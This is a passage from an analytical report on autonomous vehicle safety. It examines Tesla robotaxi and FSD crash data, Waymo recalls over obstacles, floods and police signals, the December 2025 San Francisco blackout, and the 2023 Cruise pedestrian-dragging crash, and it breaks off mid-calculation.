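Tesla's robotaxis began driving without safety monitors on board in January 2026. *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an AutoGuide article produced with AI and then edited, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi reports in NHTSA's data, up from 22 in July. It reports a median speed of 1 mph before the crash and no crashes on highways. Motorhead (2026), a commentator highly critical of Tesla, also counts 43 in the same data in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. Of these, 19 happened with a monitor in the car and 24 without one.

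The two counts agree, so the total is probably right, but only AutoGuide gives the median. A median of 1 mph means that in at least half of the reports with a recorded speed, the Tesla was stopped or moving at no more than 1 mph. It doesn't show how fast the other vehicle was going or whether the Tesla was at fault. Two of the Cybercabs, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxis, had stopped when another vehicle hit them. Two others were moving at 5 mph or less when one drove into a large water-filled pothole and the other went over a raised edge, across a sidewalk and down a curb. Both are small examples of the unusual obstacles that learned planners are supposed to handle well. According to Motorhead, a remote operator was driving in another five of the 43 reports.

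The speeds are also low because Tesla restricts paid robotaxi rides to slow surface streets and parking lots, where a planning mistake usually damages only a bumper. When Tesla tests Cybercabs elsewhere with a person at the wheel, it reports their crashes as Level 2. Four such crashes happened in September 2026, including one at 53 mph in Philadelphia and two with injuries, and none are among the 43.

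Tesla says that nobody was injured in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October. Applying the 95% bound from the previous section gives

−ln(0.05)/3.11 ≈ 0.96 injury crashes per million miles

so the true rate could be anything from zero to about 0.96. Waymo's rate of 0.67 lies inside this range. A fleet with exactly Waymo's rate would average 2.1 injury crashes over this distance and would still have none about 12% of the time. Tesla's record is therefore compatible with a rate better than Waymo's or somewhat worse. The upper limit is well below the human rate of 3.77 in Waymo's comparison, but that rate comes from other places and faster roads, so it isn't a fair benchmark for Tesla's service.

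Motorhead's reporting conflicts with Tesla's count of zero injury crashes. It says a driverless robotaxi had a crash in August or September in which somebody needed hospital treatment. Tesla may define an injury or a driverless mile differently, or one of the two accounts may be wrong. With one injury crash in 3.11 million miles, the upper limit on the injury crash rate would rise to about 1.5 per million miles. Motorhead also reports that driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. The fleet was growing at the time, so the rise alone doesn't show that the cars were driving worse.

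### Why before-and-after figures can't settle the question

Tesla's own safety report covers 12 months of driving in North America. It gives these distances per major collision:

| | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD engaged | 6,006,200 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
| Average US driver | 660,164 |

Tesla uses the first and last rows to claim that FSD is nine times safer than a human. The ratio is about three when FSD is compared with people driving Teslas, which is a fairer comparison. No one has independently audited the figures. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active in the last five seconds, whereas the federal order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over eight seconds before a crash because FSD has got into difficulty, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD.

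These figures measure FSD together with its driver. They would be good even if the software made frequent mistakes, as long as drivers corrected nearly all of them. Drivers also choose when to use FSD, and may well drive themselves in a snowstorm or a confusing car park. Both effects would make the software look better than it is.

Old and new versions are also hard to compare because much else changed around the same time as the planner. Tesla removed radar before the switch and introduced a faster computer that older cars don't have. It also halved the monthly price of FSD in April 2024, soon after version 12 came out, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The lower price probably attracted new drivers, who may have been less experienced at supervising the software than the enthusiasts who had paid more. Version 15 changes the supervision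 again, with less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving modes.

Motorhead notes that the share of FSD miles driven off highways also rose, from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. If FSD had 0.3 major collisions per million miles off highways and 0.1 on highways (invented rates), this shift would raise the overall rate by 7% with no change to the software.

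Crash counts rose by much more than that. Motorhead finds 414 crashes with airbag deployment off highways in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% from a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. A shift from highways to cities can't explain a large rise in both. Growth in total mileage might, although Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles. But the federal crash reports for Level 2 systems also include Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, and Tesla withholds the software version, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for a particular version of FSD.

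For the same reason, the fatal crashes that journalists have found in these reports are hard to use as evidence about the network. A report that the system was engaged doesn't show that it caused the crash. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the latest cases. TechRadar describes two earlier ones, both from October 2025, in which a Tesla stopped on a busy freeway and another vehicle hit it. The software may have braked for something that wasn't there, or stopped because the driver had fallen asleep or become ill. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* covers a Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

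Tesla may hold the data for a much better comparison. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, with separate figures for FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. That period begins about three months before the network replaced the written code on highways. If Tesla also separated highway miles from city miles, investigators could compare FSD's highway crash rate just before and after the switch, in the same cars and with mostly the same drivers. City driving already used the network, so any change in its crash rate over those months would help show how much of the highway change had other causes.

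## Unusual obstacles and flooded roads

Recall filings can sometimes show why a car hit something, which crash rates can't. A company that finds a safety defect has to describe it to NHTSA, even if the recall is only a software update. Waymo's filings about a towed pickup, a utility pole, gates and chains, and a flooded road are unusually useful because they describe failures of a fleet that has no driver to correct them.

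### Four ways to fail at an obstacle

- **Not detected.** The software has no record of the obstacle. The car drives as if the road were empty.
- **Misclassified.** The software registers something but takes it for something else, such as a concrete block for a cardboard box.
- **Mispredicted.** The software knows what the object is but is wrong about where it will go.
- **Wrong decision.** The software has understood the situation well enough, and the planner still chooses a bad path or speed.

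Classification errors can cause prediction errors. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time it changed the label, it stopped using her earlier movement to forecast her path, so the forecast was wrong too.

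Waymo did not enter a cause in the designated field on any of the four recall forms, so the types in this table are inferred from its descriptions of the defects.

| Filed | Obstacle | Vehicles | Type of failure | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Pickup towed at an angle | 444 | Mispredicted | New software |
| June 2024 | Utility pole | 672 | Misclassified | New software and map |
| May 2025 | Gates and chains | 1,212 | Unclear | New software |
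| May 2026 | Flooded road | 3,791 | Wrong decision | Limits on where and when cars drive |

The vehicle counts mostly reflect the size of Waymo's fleet, because every car with the affected software counts as defective.

### The towed pickup and the pole

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup was angled into the next lane, where a Waymo car approaching from behind hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo wrote that its software may have incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International quotes the company blaming a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup.

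Waymo doesn't explain how the mismatch misled the forecast, but a simple model shows how it could. Cars normally move roughly in the direction they point. Suppose the software assumes this of a towed vehicle that is moving at 10 metres per second and points 10 degrees away from the lane's direction. It would predict that the vehicle will move about 3.5 metres to one side within two seconds, which is a full lane's width, and so clear the lane. A towed vehicle doesn't make that move, so the forecast would be wrong each time the software repeated it.

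Waymo called such a combination of vehicles exceptionally rare, but every Waymo car that came up behind this one could make the same mistake. Waymo began installing new software nine days later and finished on 12 January. It didn't say whether engineers had retrained a network or written a rule for towed vehicles.

Waymo's pole recall followed a collision on 21 May 2024, when an empty car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo lists four conditions for such a crash in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). The pole had to be within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the driving surface. The perception system had to give the pole a low "damage score". The pole had to be in the car's intended path, and there could be nothing else nearby that the car would avoid anyway.

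Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm would come from hitting the object. Without such an estimate, a car would brake for every drifting plastic bag. The pole had a score, so the software had detected it and then misjudged what type of object it was. Waymo changed the software, which might help with any pole. It also added hard edges around poles to the map, but this helps only with poles that have been mapped.

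### Gates and chains

NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after Waymo cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers. The agency first cited seven collisions, and Waymo later told it about nine more. None of the 16 caused an injury. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes them to how its software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection." That wording covers nearly every type of failure, so we can't tell which type caused these collisions.

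Chains are hard to detect. If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart, they are about 9 centimetres apart at a distance of 50 metres, and a chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between two of them. The road underneath and beyond the chain looks clear.

Waymo wrote that it already knew about the problem and was working on it when NHTSA's investigation began. It rolled out the last of several updates to its whole fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024. According to Waymo, this update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions. The latest collision in the filing happened on 11 December, during that rollout, and Waymo doesn't say which version the car was running.

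### Detecting objects without naming them

An ordinary object detector is trained to find specific categories, such as cars and pedestrians, so it may miss a ladder or a mattress. *Occupancy prediction* avoids much of this problem. The software divides the space around the car into small cubes, and a network estimates the chance that each one contains something solid. The planner then avoids filled cubes, whatever is in them. Tesla presented such a network in 2022.

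A space 80 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6.4 metres high can be divided into 640,000 cubes, each 40 centimetres wide. Engineers can get training examples without labelling objects by combining lidar scans from several moments, which show where solid surfaces were. Some networks also estimate how the contents of each cube are moving. That could help with a towed pickup, because the network can base its estimate on the pickup's actual movement instead of the direction it faces.

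The method has trouble with thin objects. A chain 2 centimetres thick fills only about 0.2% of each cube it runs through, so a network can easily classify those cubes as empty. Engineers also have to decide how the method should handle steam, leaves and plastic bags. If they add a way to ignore harmless objects, the method can make the same kind of mistake as Waymo's damage score.

A hazard may also have an ordinary shape. In August 2023 a Cruise robotaxi drove into wet concrete in San Francisco and got stuck. Fresh concrete is flat and continuous, like a road, so knowing which cubes of space were filled might not have helped. The car needed to recognise the material, or the cones and workers around it.

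A system trained on a great deal of data can still fail to avoid a solid object on an open road. In September 2025, Electrek reported that two Tesla owners trying to cross the United States on FSD had hit a piece of metal debris on a California highway, though they had noticed it several seconds ahead. Their video can't show whether the network missed the object or detected it but treated it as harmless.

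### A flood the car had noticed

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." Navarro and Clayton (2026) report in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Another empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater in the city about two weeks earlier, according to a local report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo to resume service in San Antonio after two flooding incidents*.

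This was the wrong decision, because the software had enough information to stop. The depth was uncertain, but people can't judge depth well from the surface either, and the usual advice to them is to turn around. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle, where the main danger is losing grip, but it doesn't help much if the water is deep enough to float the car.

A planner can make this mistake even when its perception is good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it estimates a 10% chance of dangerously deep water and assigns a 50-point penalty to stopping on a fast road. If the penalty for driving into deep water is 1,000 points, the average penalty for continuing is 100, so the car stops. If the deep-water penalty is only 300 points, the average is 30, and the car drives in. Imitation could produce a similar result, because a network that averaged the behavior of drivers who stopped at floods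 and drivers who went through would drive in slowly. Waymo hasn't said whether anything like this happened.

### Keeping cars away from floods

On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) calls the remedy a software update, but the recall filing describes only these restrictions and states that Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

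The restrictions make a fleet safer by reducing how often its cars meet floods, which is a good reason to impose them quickly, but they don't change how a car responds to a flood. If a fleet meets ten floods a month and drives into half of them, avoiding nine of the ten cuts failures from five a month to about 0.5. The chance of driving into the remaining flood is still one in two.

The restrictions also work only if someone knows that a flood is coming. A month later, on 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that an empty Waymo car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect. A burst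 water main would come with no weather warning, and Waymo didn't answer when a reporter asked how its cars would respond to one.

AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that exchange and the experience of Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the newspaper whose Waymo got stuck three times on one trip. It first pulled over into a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Finally, under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, which held more water, while other cars got through on the left.

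The second of these looks different from the San Antonio failure, because a car that doesn't slow down has probably missed the water or taken it for a shallow puddle. This inference rests only on a passenger's account, but it suggests that Waymo had trouble recognising floods as well as deciding what to do about them. By 25 May, Waymo had suspended service in six US cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

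### Stopping in the shallow lane

When San Francisco flooded on 18 November 2026, Waymo had been following the storm for hours and had reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The mayor still counted at least five Waymo cars stuck on flooded streets.

Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that one car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. A passenger elsewhere said that his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. Stopping before water of unknown depth is much better than driving into a creek, but these cars still handled the flood badly because they held up traffic during an emergency.

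Waymo may have made its software more cautious after April, in which case the people behind the car bear some of the effects of its brittleness. The company hasn't published enough to confirm this. Not every car stopped before reaching floodwater, and CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one that was disabled in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard.

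Human drivers often judge a flooded road by watching other cars cross it. On Oak Street and under the Atlanta bridge, traffic showed which lane was passable, but neither robotaxi made good use of that. Learned planners are supposed to pick up what rare situations share with ordinary driving, and following a line of moving cars is common to both.

Five days after the San Francisco storm, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before another storm arrived. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote in a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

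### Which failures came back

The flooding problem came back after the April restrictions. Waymo's first remedy didn't change how its cars drive through water, so the recurrence isn't evidence that training failed to fix the problem.

The record is better for gates and chains. The nine later collisions happened over about nine and a half months. At that pace, about four more would have happened between the end of the rollout and the filing in May 2025, but the filing lists none. If the list is complete up to that date, the chance of such a gap without any real improvement is about 1%.

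None of Waymo's later obstacle recalls involves a towed vehicle. Waymo had driven just over 10 million driverless miles when it announced the pickup recall (Waymo, 2024). At one such encounter per 10 million miles, its cars would have met about 26 more by June 2026. But that rate is based on a single encounter, so the true number could be anywhere from none to well over 100. The same uncertainty applies to the utility pole case, although Waymo's cars presumably pass poles in alleys far more often than they meet badly towed pickups.

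Waymo's earlier recalls involved misprediction and misclassification, while a later one involved a wrong decision. This might mean that Waymo's perception and prediction improved faster than its planning, but the evidence is weak. Waymo doesn't disclose how much of each version was learned, and the Atlanta car that entered water at normal speed probably had a perception problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on a July 2026 recall over freeway construction zones, also cites both failing to recognise the zone and prioritising the wrong hazard.

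## Emergency scenes, hand signals and failed traffic lights

A driverless car has to recognise and avoid a flooded road, but at an emergency scene it also has to work out what officials want drivers to do. An officer's raised hand overrides a green light. A fire engine may be parked across two lanes or come towards the car on the wrong side of the road. Police may have cleared an empty lane so that somebody can work there, but its markings look the same as when it is open to traffic.

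### What the car has to do

The car has to detect the scene, identify who has authority there, interpret that person's instruction, and remember it if the person disappears from view. A mistake in any of these steps can send the car into a closed junction.

**Noticing the scene.** Some scenes have no flashing lights or sirens to attract attention. A traffic light without power shows no colour, so a network that sorts lights into red, amber and green cannot classify it. The car can still treat the junction correctly if its map records a light there. Austin police say that Waymo's cars have failed to recognise funeral processions and have entered areas that police had closed, according to GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation based on city records. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* mentions a Waymo that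 drove through a police standoff in Los Angeles while officers held a suspect at gunpoint.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. Obeying only people in uniform would guard against pranksters, but the car would then ignore a bystander who directs traffic around a crash before the police arrive.

The same sweep of a police officer's arm can mean "go" to one driver and "wait" to another, depending on whom the officer is facing. Even reading the signal correctly may not settle what the car should do. Hogan gives the example of a police detour that leads onto a freeway where the robotaxi isn't allowed to drive.

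If an officer signals a car to wait and a bus then passes between them, the order still applies. A planner that uses only current camera images would lose the order when the bus blocked its view of the officer.

### The officer hidden by traffic

Waymo filed a recall over manual traffic control on 19 November 2026, after a crash at a junction where police were directing traffic. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* summarises the filing. On 8 May, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction seemed clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

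TecnoAndroid adds that the system kept no memory of the gesture, and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* likewise says that the car "apparently forgot" the order. That is plausible, but the software may instead have stored the instruction and dropped it after a few seconds, or concluded that the officer had left. The car also entered the junction without a view behind the obstruction, which would have been risky even if no officer had been there.

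Waymo's remedy was a software update, which it began installing in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished installing on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) notes that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Reports of the filing don't explain what the update changed, and the update is too recent for a lack of further crashes to be strong evidence that it works.

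A hand-written rule for remembering an officer's order must specify when the order expires. Suppose the car holds a "stop" order for five seconds after losing sight of the officer. An 18-metre bus passing at 2 metres per second would hide the officer for about nine seconds, so the car would move off too early. If the order never expires, the car could wait indefinitely after the officer has walked away. Engineers could instead give a network a longer history of camera images, but in earlier experiments, networks with longer histories sometimes learned to repeat the driver's last action.

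### Passing the patrol cars on Interstate 280

On the day Waymo finished that update, one of its cars tried to get past a police blockade on northbound Interstate 280. California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic so debris could be cleared from the road. In a "traffic break", as Hogan describes it, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across every lane so nobody can pass.

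The Waymo reached the stopped traffic near John Daly Boulevard and tried to go around it. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes video of the car edging towards an opening beside the patrol cars and pausing before officers closed the gap. Rivers reports that it also drove briefly on the shoulder. Several officers blocked it with their vehicles, and it then stayed behind them. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists the event among the reasons for the state's freeway ban.

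Waymo hasn't explained why the car steered around the patrol cars. Since it did, it had probably detected them as vehicles but didn't recognize what they were doing. It is usually right to overtake a slow vehicle when the road beyond it is clear, and a car has to do something similar to get past a double-parked van. Here the resemblance to ordinary driving would have led a planner to the wrong choice, which weakens the claim that learned planners cope with rare situations by using what those situations share with common ones. A hand-written planner could make the same mistake if nobody had written an exception for patrol cars.

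Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California. He recalls that his first one confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car because the officer was swerving with lights flashing and clearly didn't want to be overtaken. A planner needs to make a similar inference, because engineers can't list every way police might improvise a blockade.

### Robotaxis and fire crews in 2022 and 2023

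San Francisco's firefighters complained about robotaxis over several years. In April 2022, a driverless Cruise car met a fire engine that was using the oncoming lane to pass a double-parked rubbish truck. The robotaxi stopped and stayed there, so the engine couldn't get through until the truck's driver ran back and moved the truck. In January 2023, firefighters broke a window of another Cruise car to stop it from driving over their hoses. By August, the Fire Department had logged about 55 reports of robotaxis interfering with its work that year. These reports don't give a failure rate, because crews chose what to write down and the count wasn't adjusted for miles driven.

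On 17 August 2023, a Cruise robotaxi carrying a passenger entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The passenger went to hospital with injuries Cruise described as non-severe. Cruise said its car had detected the siren, but that buildings hid the engine until it was close. The engine had also moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light, which made its path harder to predict. The car braked too late. A careful driver who hears a siren can slow down on a green light before knowing where the sound came from, so the limited view doesn't fully excuse the software.

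The next day, California's DMV asked Cruise to halve its driverless fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night. Like Waymo's later flood restrictions, the cut only reduced how often the cars encountered the problem.

### The December 2025 blackout

Most of the 2022 and 2023 cases involved one or two cars. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled across the city.

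GSMinfo reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, and that people had to move about 60 of them by hand. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* lists 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections, while HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* says that at least 63 cars needed manual retrieval. The three smaller figures may describe largely the same cars. The 1,600 figure counts stops, and one car could account for several.

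One robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Firefighters on their way to the substation lost several minutes clearing another robotaxi out of their way. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck bound for an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but the mayor apparently didn't learn this until later. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone.

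Waymo explained the failure three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The outage produced so many requests at once that they backed up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

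The car's basic rule for dark lights therefore seems to have worked most of the time, and much of the trouble came from the human help behind it. CBS News instead reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with the company. Both could be true, since some cars may have been in a queue for help while others had no connection. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that the cars may also have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo may have had a poor system for prioritizing requests.

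### How a cautious rule can block a city

Requesting help at a confusing junction is sensible for a single car, but the effect on traffic depends on how many other cars are requesting help at the same time.

Suppose that during a blackout each car needs an answer from staff after every 16 minutes of driving. Each answer takes one minute, and staff can give at most 40 answers a minute across the city (the numbers are invented). If the blackout affects 80 cars, they need about 5 answers a minute, so there is hardly any queue and about 5 cars are stopped at any moment.

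If the blackout affects 800 cars, they would send about 47 questions a minute with no queue, but the staff can answer only 40. The queue grows until each car gets an answer only once every 20 minutes. Each car drives for 16 of those minutes and stands for the other 4, so about 160 cars are standing at any moment. That is more than thirty times as many as in a fleet of 80 cars, although the fleet is only ten times larger.

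Congestion can make this much worse. If each answer now takes two minutes, staff can give only 20 a minute. Each car then gets an answer every 40 minutes and is stopped for 24 of them, so 480 of the 800 cars are stopped at any time. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car at the back of such a jam can't act on an answer until the car in front moves, so staff would have to deal with the jam as a whole.

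Human drivers also cause jams in blackouts, but they decide separately and don't all wait for the same 70 or so remote workers. A fleet shares its software, its staff and often its mobile network, so one weakness can affect hundreds of cars within minutes. Sixty stalls that would be a nuisance if spread over a year can block ambulances if they happen in one evening.

Cars can also fail at the same time just because they are in the same place. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A driver could have avoided this by leaving earlier or charging first, so changing how Waymo dispatches its cars is probably part of the remedy.

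### Stopping or driving on

Stopping is an attractive default when the software has low confidence in its interpretation of a scene, because a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone. Driving on keeps the road clear but risks a crash if that interpretation is wrong. The better choice depends on how often stopping prevents a crash.

If asking for confirmation prevented one crash per 100,000 dark junctions (an invented rate), it would have prevented an average of 0.07 crashes over the 7,000 that Waymo's cars crossed during the blackout. That is a small benefit to weigh against blocking an ambulance. If it prevented one crash per 1,000 junctions, it would have prevented seven, and the confirmations would be much easier to justify. Waymo could estimate the real rate from how often remote assistants tell a car not to go, but it hasn't published that figure.

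After the blackout, Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", which should shorten queues. But if an earthquake caused the power cut, a car that crosses decisively might drive onto a damaged road. Philip Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis will handle an earthquake properly. Waymo's school-bus recall shows the danger of moving off too readily. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

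A car can often avoid both dangers by finishing its crossing and then parking at the kerb. Most of Waymo's cars did pull over during the blackout, according to CBS News. Smith thinks a car that waits for help in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't stop, is arguably Level 3, not Level 4. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, partly blames regulators. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that the rules required one.

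### Who moves the stuck car

Waymo says it had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars by December 2025, and more than 30,000 by a city hearing in March 2026. At that hearing, the company took full responsibility for the communication gaps during the blackout. It also said it had become better at bringing in extra staff during a crisis, but gave no numbers, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026).

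Training helps firefighters move stalled robotaxis but doesn't prevent the stalls. Blasting News reports at least six recent cases in which police or firefighters had to move a Waymo themselves. In August 2025, one got stuck near a roadside fire on Interstate 280 in Redwood City, despite remote help. A Highway Patrol officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, complained that first responders were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance. In Austin, officers have learned to knock on the window of an empty car to make it call for support.

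When the software can't handle these situations, remote assistants have to step in, and when they are overloaded, the work falls to public employees. Waymo has declined to say how often its own roadside teams have to intervene, so outsiders can't tell whether such cases are becoming rarer per mile.

Since July 2026, California law has let emergency officials mark off an area electronically, and a company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. This should keep more cars from approaching a fire, but a car already stuck there may be unable to leave. The state's April rules also let the DMV impose targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet, as Freedom Bunker notes. After the July fireworks, Lurie asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo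 meltdown* (2026). The city now uses digital boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events.

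## The 2023 Cruise dragging and driving after a collision

Pulling over usually benefits other road users more than stopping in a traffic lane, but on 2 October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired, and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators. Koopman combined the two into one timeline and judged the software more harshly. Much of Exponent's analysis is redacted, but outsiders can still follow the car's decisions almost moment by moment and can sometimes tell whether a neural network or hand-written code made them.

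### The sequence of events

Shortly before 9:30 p.m., the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light on the north side of Market Street, in the right-hand lane, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, both cars set off, and a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

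The table gives times relative to the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the road | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
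| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | 0, rising to 7.7 mph at most |
| 5.8 | A fault monitor triggers another stop | 7.7 mph at most |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good | 0 |

### A correct prediction and a missed collision

Cruise's software had separate parts for perception, prediction and planning. Exponent describes the prediction model as "end-to-end deep learning-based", so this part was learned. The software had been tracking the woman for about 30 seconds when she stepped into the road, and it soon predicted correctly that she would be out of the robotaxi's lane before the car arrived.

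The robotaxi sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian spent in its lane. Koopman thinks this may have broken California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and reduce speed. The law also allows "any other action" that keeps the pedestrian safe, so whether the car broke it is debatable. But pedestrians don't always move as forecast. Koopman points out that if she had noticed the Nissan in time, she might have run back towards the pavement and into the robotaxi's path. If the robotaxi had stayed slow, it would have had more room to stop. It is unclear from Exponent's public account whether the planner that made the car accelerate was learned or hand-written.

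About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. Exponent found that the software compared each path with the robotaxi's own planned path but did not account for a possible collision between the woman and the Nissan.

Braking for every such forecast would cause many needless stops, because pedestrians and cars in a city are often on conflicting paths until one gives way. That objection no longer applied once the Nissan had hit her. Cars rarely hit pedestrians in the next lane, so a rule to slow down when that happens would interrupt few trips. As with floods, an engineer could write that rule without waiting for recorded examples.

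The software lost track of the pedestrian about 0.9 seconds after the Nissan hit her, and from then on it detected her only intermittently. The public account doesn't describe how the tracking worked. Koopman argues that a car shouldn't "forget" a pedestrian who has just been struck a few feet away, since she must still be nearby. The Waymo car described in the previous section, which drove off after traffic hid a police officer, may have had a similar weakness.

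The robotaxi eventually braked because it detected that something occupied the space ahead, though it had not identified it as a person. Detecting obstacles without identifying them is a useful safeguard, but here it worked too late. A "collision checker" predicted an impact 0.41 seconds ahead. Such checks are often written code rather than learned, but Cruise's could have been either.

### Could the robotaxi have stopped?

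When the woman landed in its lane, the robotaxi was moving at 18.4 mph (8.23 metres per second) and was 21.5 feet (6.55 metres) from the point where it hit her. To stop within a distance d from a speed v, a car needs a steady deceleration of

a = v²/(2d) = 8.23²/(2 × 6.55) ≈ 5.2 m/s²

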